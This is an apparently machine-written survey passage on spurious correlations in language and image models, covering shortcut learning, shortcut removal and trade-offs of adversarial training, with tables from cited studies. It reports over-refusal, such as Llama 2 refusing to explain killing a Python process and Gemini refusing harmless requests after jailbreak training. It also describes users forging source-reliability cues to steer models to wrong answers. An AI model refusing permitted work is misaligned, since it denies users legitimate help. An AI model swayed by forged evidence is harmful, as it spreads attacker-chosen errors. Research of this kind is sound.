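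A bare remark such as "I believe the answer is B" gives a model little evidence beyond its own view of the answers. If the model assumes that all users are equally reliable, then under Bayes' rule it should compare the probabilities it assigns to its own answer and the user's. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced model did something close to this. No training method can extract more information from the remark, so a model that needs more has to ask the user for a reason or look the answer up.

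Even when a prompt describes its source, the description may be false. Shapira and colleagues found that the frontier models they tested followed wrong suggestions more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. A user's report of a lookup tool's result also swayed most of the models nearly as much as the tool's own output, although a user can invent such a result. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless guess can be right. By that standard, a model that changes its answer because of a convincing forgery has updated reasonably, but it still gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Training a model to respond to signs of reliability therefore gives attackers more reason to forge them, unless the model can check those signs against something the attacker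 doesn't control.

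## How do spurious correlations link unfamiliar data, attacks and prompt wording?

A model can learn correlations that nobody meant it to learn, such as the link between the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in some datasets. Researchers call a rule based on such a correlation a shortcut. A single shortcut can make a model fail on unfamiliar data, on reworded prompts and under attacks that exploit it.

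Suppose that a model has to say whether a second sentence contradicts the first, and that it looks only for "never".

| Situation | First sentence | Second sentence | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | The shop is open from nine to five. | The shop is never open in the morning. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Unfamiliar data (a staff rulebook) | Staff must lock the shop at five. | Staff must never leave the shop unlocked after five. | No contradiction | Contradiction |
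| Rewording | The shop is open from nine to five. | The shop stays shut all morning. | Contradiction | No contradiction |
| Attack | The shop is open from nine to five. | The shop is open at ten, and true is never false. | No contradiction | Contradiction |

The correlation breaks in the new domain because rulebooks often use "never" to restate a rule. The rewording removes the word, and the attacker adds it in a phrase that doesn't affect the right answer. The survey by Kumar and Mishra suggests this common-cause account of robustness but doesn't test it.

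### How far one word can move an answer

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive the size of the effect. Let *q* be the probability of a contradiction given only the core features, and *p* the model's probability when the spurious feature *S* has the value *s*. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly, and that core and spurious features are independent once the label is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

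$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(S=s \mid \text{contradiction})}{P(S=s \mid \text{no contradiction})},$$

where the probabilities in λ come from the training data.

Real data show how large λ can be. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. Negation words such as "never" and "not" occur in the second sentence of 32% of MNLI's contradictions and, by the paper's figures, about 14% of the other pairs. A negation word therefore multiplies the odds of a contradiction by about 2.3, and its absence by about 0.8. If the core features make a contradiction 40% likely, the model's estimate is 60% with a negation word and 35% without one, so a single word can change the answer.

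All three failures come from λ. On new data the correlation may be different, but the model still adds the old λ. A rewording that changes *s* changes the answer even though the core features are the same. An attacker can choose the value of *s* that moves the answer furthest in the wrong direction. Matton and colleagues also count "agree with the user" and "prefer option A" as shortcuts, so this account may explain some of the sycophancy that consistency training tries to remove.

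The formula also explains why models learn shortcuts. Among training pairs like the one above, 60% of those with a negation word are contradictions, so a model that ignored the word would be less accurate on familiar data. The account therefore predicts that removing a shortcut will improve all three kinds of robustness wherever the shortcut caused the failures, but will somewhat reduce clean accuracy.

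### Sentence structure as a shortcut

A sentence's grammatical structure can act as a shortcut, just as a word can. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked whether models link this structure to a subject area. They describe structure by a syntactic template, a frequent sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If that template mostly appears in geography questions, a model may answer "France" partly because of the structure. In their main example, a model also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

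To control the correlation, Shaib and colleagues built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. It covers 10,225 subjects and 17 types of relation, such as a place's country or a person's occupation. Each relation counts as a domain and has its own template, with deliberately vague wording that gives no hint of the domain. The researchers trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters to complete sentences built from these templates, then tested them on five versions of each prompt.

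| Version | What changes | Example for the country relation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | Similar words, same structure | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | Opposite words, same structure | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
| Disfluent | Random words, same structure | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
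| Paraphrase | Same meaning, new structure | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … |

They ran each version with the relation's own template and with one from another domain, for example by asking for a country in a sentence structure that training had used only for genres. The table shows accuracy for the Instruct models, which had already been trained to follow instructions.

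| Version | 1B: own → other domain | 7B: own → other domain | 13B: own → other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The 7B model's accuracy on the exact wording fell from 0.92 in the training domain to 0.51 across domains, while its accuracy on antonym prompts in the training domain was still 0.90. The 13B model's accuracy fell even more across domains, and versions without instruction training showed similar drops. Paraphrasing the prompts within the training domain lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.75. But structure alone isn't sufficient. When random words filled the template, accuracy was at most 0.27, so the answer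 to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical of these models.

The experiment's design probably exaggerates the problem. The wording is so vague that only the template indicates which relation to complete, which makes the template more like a core feature than a spurious one within this training set. One cross-domain prompt stated that a fundamental association links Catalonia "with its corresponding", and the model continued with "province". Shaib and colleagues counted this as an error because the expected answer was Spain. The antonym score is also weak evidence that structure overrides meaning, because to "lack a superficial detachment" means, if anything, to be connected.

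Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in existing models, using FlanV2, a collection of training instructions that puts texts from many tasks into fixed templates. For each text, they called a template in-domain if the model answered correctly with it and cross-domain if it didn't. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. On a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, accuracy was 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, 1.00 and 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.69 and 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick scored about the same in both conditions on a sentence-pair task (0.84 and 0.81), and Shaib and colleagues attribute this to memorised answers.

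They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that those models had trained on FlanV2. Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have. They also tested no reasoning models. A more basic problem is that sorting templates by success builds a drop in performance into the results. A template that makes a model fail in its original wording will probably make it fail with synonyms too, whatever the reason. These tests therefore show that the models are sensitive to how an instruction is phrased, but not that a link between structure and subject area causes this sensitivity.

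Shaib and colleagues also report that the same correlation weakened some models' refusals of harmful requests.

### Removing shortcuts from text models

Developers can weaken a shortcut by adding counterexamples to the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) uses a language model to write new examples so that each suspicious phrase appears with conflicting labels, which pushes λ towards zero. But developers first have to find the phrases and check that the model they are training relies on them.

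Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, automates both steps. GPT-4o suggests patterns as short computer tests, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation word. The system keeps those that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. If the classifier then gives the associated label a lower probability, it was relying on the pattern.

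A correlation in the data doesn't show that a model depends on it. Of the ten patterns that UNMASK selected in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Removing negation words lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by about 8 percentage points. The pattern with the strongest association, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had no confirmed effect on either model, although the test had only 27 examples.

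Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the models in several ways and tested them on HANS, a test of misleading word overlap. In each HANS pair, the second sentence reuses words from the first, whether or not the first implies it. For example, "The customer called the manager" reuses the words of "The manager called the customer" but doesn't follow from it. The method that did best on HANS pairs the main model with a simple one that is given only the patterns, so that the main model has to learn what the patterns can't explain. It also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. These are the accuracies before and after retraining with this method, averaged over three runs.

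| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 52.4% → 65.0% | 74.5% → 78.6% |
| Sentiment of film reviews, with no training on the task | 81.2% → 81.4% | 81.2% → 80.5% |
| Topics of news articles, with no training on the task | 66.8% → 61.1% | 57.6% → 55.6% |

BERT gained 12.58 percentage points on HANS and lost at most 1.2 points on ordinary MNLI pairs. This supports the spurious-correlation account for data that break the targeted shortcut. The gain did not extend to the two unrelated tasks. BERT's loss on news topics may be noise, since its results varied by several points between runs, but the results show no general improvement in out-of-distribution generalisation.

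Even on HANS, the retrained BERT often failed. When the second sentence was a misleading continuous piece of the first, retraining raised accuracy only from 1% to 19%. After retraining with either of two related methods, BERT scored between 23% and 30% on the three parts of ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models. Guessing would be expected to score 33%. Removing a few known shortcuts didn't protect BERT from people looking for other weaknesses.

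The rewritten examples also test consistency, because they remove a pattern without changing the right answer. Four retraining methods reduced the resulting shifts in BERT's predictions by 52% to 62%. Retraining only BERT's final layer reduced the shifts by 62% without a worthwhile gain on HANS, while a method that reduced them by 52% raised the HANS score by 11 points. The latter method's reduction varied widely between runs, so the comparison is uncertain. Still, if consistency and HANS scores improved for the same reason, they should improve together more closely than this.

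Another method removes a shortcut without changing the model. Matton and colleagues have an auxiliary model rewrite each input with every value of the spurious feature, then average the main model's predictions. In the negation example, the model estimates 60% with a negation word and 35% without one, so the simple average is about 47%. This average is the same whichever version the user sends, so an attacker gains nothing by adding the word, but it is still above the correct 40%. Weighting each version by how common it is in training data with the same core features would recover the 40%.

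Across six language models and two text-classification tasks, the procedure for choosing the weights did better than other methods that require no retraining, and often did nearly as well as training on balanced data. It works only if the developer already knows the shortcut and the rewriting changes nothing else.

### What removing a shortcut costs

The loss of average accuracy can be small when developers have correctly identified the shortcut. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people correlate with the label "toxic". Retraining BERT's final layer on balanced examples raised its accuracy on the worst-classified group of comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. No single method worked well on both CivilComments and HANS. Retraining the final layer did little on HANS, and the best method on HANS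 was one of the weakest on CivilComments.

A better score on some groups of comments can also come from a shifted threshold. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two versions of BERT retrained by the same method, one using UNMASK's patterns and the other using single words that correlate with toxicity. For all eight groups of people discussed in the comments, the UNMASK version was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. It was less likely to label any comment about these groups toxic, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more abuse.

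Accuracy falls much more if developers mistake a core feature for a spurious one. Words such as "excellent" and "stupid" correlate with the label of a film review because they express the reviewer's opinion. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with such words from BERT's internal representations, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 92% to 72%. Its accuracy on Yelp business reviews, which were new to it, fell from 91% to 80%. UNMASK's own check found no evidence that BERT was using any of these words as a shortcut, so following that check would have prevented the loss.

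### Training against many shortcuts at once

Nobody can list every shortcut in a model trained on much of the web, so it would help if models could learn to avoid shortcuts in general. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can learn to do this. In one of their examples, the model answers that it is raining because a person in the image is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining brightly.

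The researchers used GPT-4o and human reviewers to search 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly for errors caused by a misleading feature. They then generated pictures with and without that feature, and kept a question only if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the feature present. This left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones.

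Yang and colleagues trained two open models on some of these types and tested them on others. The table gives the models' accuracy on original images with an unseen type of misleading feature and on ordinary images.

| Training images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Llama-3.2-11B, misleading | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
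| Ordinary | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original misleading | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic misleading | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic misleading and ordinary | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on synthetic images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unseen types of misleading feature, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 14 points and Llama's by almost 17. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on shortcuts for part of their normal performance, as the formula for λ would predict.

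Another possible explanation is that the models learned to reject whatever answer an image most strongly suggested. This would work on the synthetic training images, where the most prominent feature always pointed to a wrong answer, but would fail on ordinary images. Similarly, in the training with majority opinions, a language model that saw only wrong majority opinions learned to avoid whatever the majority chose. Adding ordinary images to the training data recovered about half of the loss in both models but reduced the gain, which fits either explanation.

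The loss of accuracy on ordinary images also depends on the method. Training on the original misleading images improved Qwen's accuracy on unseen types by about 10 points without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images, although this set had only a tenth as many images. Telling GPT-4o to look out for spurious features, without any such training, raised its accuracy on the misleading images from 16% to 42% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by only 2 points.

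SpuriVerse tests only one of the account's three predictions. Yang and colleagues did not examine whether the trained models also became harder to attack or more consistent when prompts were reworded.

### Shortcuts that survive rewording, and failures without shortcuts

Some shortcuts make a model more consistent. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied spurious cues that models learn from post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for this stage, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model may learn to associate the behaviour with an accidental feature of the prompts. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The form of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

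Murray and colleagues searched for prompts that cause such failures in several frontier models, then reworded each of the worst ones 20 times. In most of the searches, the average failure rate fell only slightly after rewording and stayed in the tens of percent. The cues in these cases are probably features that rewording preserves, such as the topic or type of question. Rewording therefore doesn't always expose a shortcut, and a model that makes the same mistake on every version of a prompt will score well on output consistency.

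In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in factual questions. They trained small models on invented biographies in which a surname predicted details such as a person's birth city with a chosen probability. As this probability rose, models that had learned to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

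They also asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 a set of factual questions, repeating each question ten times. The models repeated the same answer more often, and with more confidence, when the names in the question and answer frequently appeared together in Wikipedia. How often names appear together is only a rough measure of spurious correlation, because they also appear together when the answer is true. But a surname stays the same however someone words the question, so stopping a model from using it as a shortcut could make its answers less consistent, the opposite of what the simple account predicts.

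Other failures can happen without spurious correlations. A model that can't read hospital abbreviations will fail on a hospital log because it lacks knowledge. When a typo turns "35" into "53", the core feature has changed. The conflict between "Pay 100" and "Pay 1000" doesn't depend on the training data. An attacker who forges a reliable source exploits a cue that the model was right to learn.

Training against attacks does not reliably remove shortcuts. It can increase a model's reliance on them, as *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) illustrates with a simulated classifier.

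## Why can training against attacks worsen performance on unfamiliar data?

Adversarial training favours features that an attacker can't easily alter. Some of those features are spurious, so the training can make a model worse on unfamiliar data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) derives this effect for linear regression, then tests for it in image classifiers.

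### A penalty on large weights

A linear regression model predicts a number *y* by multiplying each input feature in a list *x* by its weight in a list θ and adding up the results. Moayeri and colleagues assume that *y* depends only on the core features and random noise, that the spurious features correlate with the core ones, and that all the quantities follow normal distributions.

The attacker may add any change δ to the input as long as its size, measured by a norm, is at most ε. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute changes to all the features, the ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature.

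A change δ shifts the prediction by θ·δ. By a standard result, Hölder's inequality, the largest shift an attacker can cause is ε‖θ‖*q*, where *q* labels a norm that depends on the attacker's norm. For an ℓ₂ attack it is the ℓ₂ norm of the weights, for an ℓ∞ attack the ℓ₁ norm, and for an ℓ₁ attack the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker always pushes the prediction further from the true value, so the worst squared error on one input is

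$$\big(\,|y-\theta\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\,\big)^2 .$$

Let σ² be the model's average squared error without an attack. The average absolute error is then √(2/π) σ, or about 0.8σ, and averaging the worst case over all inputs gives

$$L(\theta) = \sigma^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary error, and the other two penalise large weights. The penalty is the same whether a weight belongs to a core feature or a spurious one. The best weights ignore the spurious features when there is no attack, but under attack, smaller weights can lower the worst-case loss even if they slightly increase the ordinary error.

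### Two features that nearly agree

Suppose that there is one core feature, *x*₁, and one spurious feature, *x*₂. Each has variance 1, their correlation is 0.98, and *y* equals *x*₁ plus noise with variance 0.01. One model uses only the core feature, with weights (1, 0). Another splits its weight equally, (0.5, 0.5). Splitting adds an ordinary error of

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1-x_2)^2\big] = \tfrac14\,(2 - 2\times 0.98) = 0.01,$$

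which is tiny beside the variance of *y*, about 1. But the ℓ₂ norm of the weights falls from 1 to 0.71. With ε = 0.5, an ℓ₂ attacker can shift the core-only model's prediction by 0.5, by spending the whole budget on *x*₁. Against the split model the attacker has to divide the budget, and the largest possible shift is 0.35.

| | Core only (1, 0) | Split (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no attack | 0.01 | 0.02 |
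| Worst-case loss, ℓ₂ attack | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Worst-case loss, ℓ∞ attack | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Squared error on new data where the features are independent | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Training against ℓ₂ attacks therefore favors the split model. If the two features become independent in new data, the average of (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² rises to 2, so the split model has an extra squared error of 0.5.

Even a weak ℓ₂ attack has some of this effect. The penalty pushes the core weight slightly below 1, which leaves part of *y* unexplained. A small weight *a* on the spurious feature explains some of the rest and adds only about *a*²/2 to the norm.

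An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by 0.5. This shifts both models' predictions by 0.5, because the absolute values of each model's weights sum to 1. Splitting the weight between the features therefore only adds error. The result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If *x*₂ is multiplied by 3, a weight of one third has the same effect as a weight of 1 did before. A model that uses only this enlarged feature has a worst-case loss of 0.14, compared with 0.34 for the core-only model. But on new data where the features are independent, the model that uses only the spurious feature has an extra squared error of 2. In this example, the spurious feature's scale needs to be only about 2% larger than the core feature's before training against an ℓ∞ attack gives it some weight.

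Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. Training against stronger ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks shifted more weight onto the spurious features, while training against ℓ∞ attacks did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. When they disrupted the spurious correlations, performance consistently fell more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

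Two older methods for keeping weights small produce similar patterns. Ridge regression penalises squared weights and tends to spread weight across correlated features, whereas the lasso penalises absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that adversarial training can be equivalent to either method. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) links ℓ∞ training to the lasso and reports that this training also leaves few features in use. A model that uses few features isn't necessarily safe, though, because a feature that remains may be spurious, as in the example with the enlarged *x*₂.

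Training against ℓ∞ attacks can even improve performance on unfamiliar data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. When the spurious correlation was moderate, ℓ∞ training improved accuracy on data without the correlation. When the correlation was very strong, ℓ∞ training helped only if the core feature separated the two classes more clearly than the spurious one did. Training against ℓ₂ attacks gave no reliable improvement. The study used only simulated data, because it is hard to measure how separable the features of real images or texts are.

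### Tests on twenty image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on twenty adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers of the time. Each network had five versions trained against ℓ₂ attacks and five against ℓ∞ attacks, with five attack strengths of each type. All twenty were trained on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

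These models were less accurate even on ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 scored 76% after normal training and 56% after training against the strongest ℓ₂ attack. This general loss could also explain a lower score on unfamiliar data, so Moayeri and colleagues looked at the ratio of each model's score on unfamiliar data to its score on ordinary photographs. The ratio was about the same for all models on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar damage to whole pictures. Such damage affects object and background alike and leaves their correlation in place. The ratio was lower for the adversarially trained models on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions. The theory predicts this difference, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, which may cause part of the drop.

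Two other tests measured the effect of changing the background. ImageNet-9 pastes cut-out objects onto backgrounds from either pictures of the same class or random pictures. When the backgrounds were random instead of from the same class, the ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ₂ training lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the normally trained one. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds, and in 95% of its training pictures the background matches the type of bird. The table shows how many models lost more accuracy than their normally trained counterparts when the background stopped matching.

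| Attack used in training | ImageNet-9 | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence is strong for ℓ₂ training and weak for ℓ∞ training, roughly as the derivation predicts. But the derivation doesn't explain why some ℓ∞-trained versions of a wider ResNet relied on backgrounds less than the normally trained network did. Moayeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input. But in a photograph, a spurious feature can be a property of the object itself, such as its colour.

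### Robust features can be spurious

The ℓ₂-trained classifiers relied more on backgrounds, which are spurious features. This suggests that the explanation in several earlier papers is incomplete. Those papers had argued that attacks succeed because models rely on spurious features that an attacker can manipulate, in which case adversarial training should reduce that reliance.

Moayeri and colleagues then added a spurious feature to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave most pictures from five classes a slight red tint and most pictures from the other five a green one. They trained ResNet-18 normally on several such datasets and attacked each model on test pictures tinted in the same way. The more closely the tint matched the class in training, the more accurate the model was under attack. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as accuracy without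 an attack. A tint that covers the whole picture is presumably hard to cancel with small changes, so the model can still use it to narrow the picture down to the right five classes.

Whether an attacker can change a feature doesn't depend on whether the feature determines the right answer. A faint texture and a forest background can both be spurious, but an attacker can erase only the texture without anyone noticing. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the texture and may reward reliance on the forest. Tramèr and colleagues' "overly robust" features, such as the number of bright pixels in a handwritten 8, are another example.

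### Fine-tuned models and the three-way trade-off

Developers now usually start with a model that has already learned from a large dataset and fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular task. In the 2025 conference paper *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues followed 231 image models through fine-tuning, using seven methods and six benchmarks. On Caltech256, a set of pictures in 256 classes, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for four of the methods. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture instead rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off.

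Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the models first reusing robust features from earlier training, then learning fragile ones that raise accuracy on the new task. They didn't train the models against attacks, so their results can't establish whether doing so would have worsened performance on unfamiliar data. They also measured the two kinds of robustness on different datasets. Their results suggest that ordinary training can weaken a model against attacks without a similar loss on unfamiliar data.

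The size of the loss depended on which weights the developers changed. Updating every weight, or only the final layer, gave a poor balance between accuracy and robustness to attack. BitFit, which changes only the constants that a network adds at each step, gave the best balance on the two simplest datasets. A method that inserts small trainable modules did slightly better on three harder datasets.

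*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial training to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The paper describes a three-way trade-off between accuracy on familiar data, on unfamiliar data and under attack, and proposes a method, GRACE, to reduce it. In the table, TeCoA and PMG-AFT are earlier adversarial training methods. "Shifted" is the average over three variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and artistic renderings. "Hard photographs" are unaltered pictures that researchers collected because classifiers tend to get them wrong.

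| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet, under attack | Shifted | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 63.4% | 0.0% | 55.6% | 35.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 0.0% | 56.0% | 25.8% |
| TeCoA | 52.5% | 24.4% | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2% | 26.8% | 41.6% | 10.6% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 25.4% | 54.4% | 22.7% |

The earlier methods made CLIP much worse on unfamiliar pictures, but they made it worse on ImageNet too. Moayeri and colleagues' ratio helps separate the loss specific to unfamiliar pictures from the general loss. On the shifted pictures, TeCoA kept 71% of its ImageNet accuracy, compared with 75% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the hard photographs, it kept only 14%, compared with 34%. Most of the damage on shifted pictures therefore looks like a general loss of accuracy, while the damage on hard photographs goes well beyond it.

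GRACE combines three techniques:

- It freezes CLIP's original weights and trains only small matrices added to them, a widely used method called LoRA.
- At each step it searches for small changes to those added weights that would raise the loss, and trains the model to do well despite them.
- It compares three internal representations of each image: the normal one, the one for an attacked version of the image, and the one that the altered weights produce. It penalises the volume of the box that these three lists of numbers span, which is close to zero when they nearly coincide.

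The volume is also zero if only two of the three coincide, so the third technique encourages agreement without strictly forcing it.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, GRACE lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet, 1.6 on the shifted pictures and 3.1 on the hard photographs. It raises accuracy under attack from zero to 25%, so an attacker can still make the model fail on three images out of four. GRACE protects the model about as well as the earlier methods do, but avoids most of the accuracy loss they cause.

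Part of the improvement comes from training fewer weights. When Chopra and colleagues combined TeCoA with LoRA, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.0%, and its average on unfamiliar data, which here includes eight other image collections, rose from 38.0% to 45.0%. A version of PMG-AFT that also trains few weights reached 70.0% on ImageNet and 52.0% on unfamiliar data, compared with 74.2% and 57.0% for GRACE.

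Chopra and colleagues attribute the loss on unfamiliar data partly to weights drifting from their original values, but their own results fit this explanation only loosely. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% of their original size and lowered performance on the eight other datasets by about 2 points, while PMG-AFT moved them by only 13% and lowered performance by 14 points. None of their tests separates objects from backgrounds, so it is unclear whether GRACE makes CLIP rely less on spurious features or avoids the loss in some other way.

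### Does the result apply to text?

Edits to text are discrete, unlike a 1% change in a pixel's brightness, and they have no natural norm, so the derivation doesn't apply to them directly.

One substitute is to count edited words. Suppose a linear model adds up a weight for each of several words, and the attacker may replace one word. The attacker can then change the total by at most the largest single weight. This is the same penalty as in the ℓ₁ case, where a model gains most by splitting its weight, since (0.5, 0.5) halves the damage. A limit on the number of edits would therefore reward a model for relying on many clues, including spurious ones. If the attacker may use only synonyms, training should also favour features that no synonym can change, such as a person's name or the length of the text.

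These predictions come from a linear model, and language models are far from linear. After Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa models against synonym swaps, the models missed more antonyms, which is compatible with the predictions. But the experiment doesn't show which features the models relied on instead.

Another substitute is to attack the embeddings of individual words. Embeddings are lists of numbers, so a norm can measure the size of a change, although most altered lists don't correspond to any real word. Experiments of this type have mostly found that training against attacks improves performance on unfamiliar data. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, trained BERT on one kind of text and tested it on another.

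| Trained on → tested on | Normal training | ℓ₂ training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expert film reviews → long amateur reviews | 90.1% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Long amateur reviews → short expert reviews | 87.0% | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Telephone conversations → letters | 82.5% | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| Telephone conversations → face-to-face conversations | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

In four further tests, the models judged how similar two sentences are. ℓ₂ training helped in two of these tests and ℓ∞ training in three. Accuracy on familiar text stayed about the same, whereas the adversarially trained image classifiers had lost a lot of accuracy on familiar images.

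Yi and colleagues also prove that a model whose loss barely changes under small changes to its training inputs will do well on new data if those data are close enough to the training data. This is compatible with Moayeri and colleagues' result because the two results concern different kinds of unfamiliar data. Long film reviews use much the same words of praise as short ones, so correlations learned from one probably still hold for the other. Yi and colleagues note that their guarantee becomes too weak to be useful for distant data, such as cartoons for a model trained on photographs.

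HANS, the test of misleading word overlap, is a better test of the prediction because a known shortcut fails on it. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT and RoBERTa rely on this shortcut after training on MNLI. Rewriting sentence pairs to remove the overlap lowered the predicted probability that one sentence follows from the other by 11 to 15 percentage points. In *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that HANS scores rose from 55.4% after normal training to between 62.0% and 65.8% after three kinds of adversarial training on embeddings. The scores should have fallen if adversarial training had strengthened the shortcut. Accuracy on medical sentence pairs, another unfamiliar domain, also rose, from 43.2% to between 56.8% and 60.6%.

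The HANS result is weaker evidence than it looks. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found that copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores scored from 5% to 55% on one of the six HANS categories. If the categories are equally large, that variation alone could move the overall score by about 8 points, which is close to the reported gains of 7 to 10 points. Pereira and colleagues' own method also limited each change to 0.00001 in the ℓ∞ norm. Changes that small may mainly smooth the model's behaviour rather than make it favour one feature over another. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the theory also predicts more reliance on a spurious feature only if that feature's scale is larger, and nobody knows the scale of word overlap inside BERT.

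Researchers could test this directly by planting a spurious feature of known strength in the training text and training the same language model with and without attacks. They would then compare the two versions, at equal clean accuracy, on text where the correlation is reversed. No one seems to have published such a test on a large language model. Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of robustness in Llama 2 and Mixtral, but their comparison involved no training. Chatbot developers do train their models against attacks, but mostly against jailbreaks, where the desired response is a refusal and the spurious feature may be a word that only sounds dangerous.

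## What do defences against attacks cost a language model on harmless requests?

Llama 2 refused to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, saying it would not harm "any living being, including a Python process". Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) give this example in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of open models. The model refused because of the word "kill", which often appears in harmful requests but is a spurious feature here.

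Training a language model against attacks often makes it refuse harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. For instance, consistency training against jailbreaks made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse about a quarter of one set of harmless requests. Some defences also damage abilities unrelated to safety, such as arithmetic or using software tools.

### Signs of an attack in place of intent

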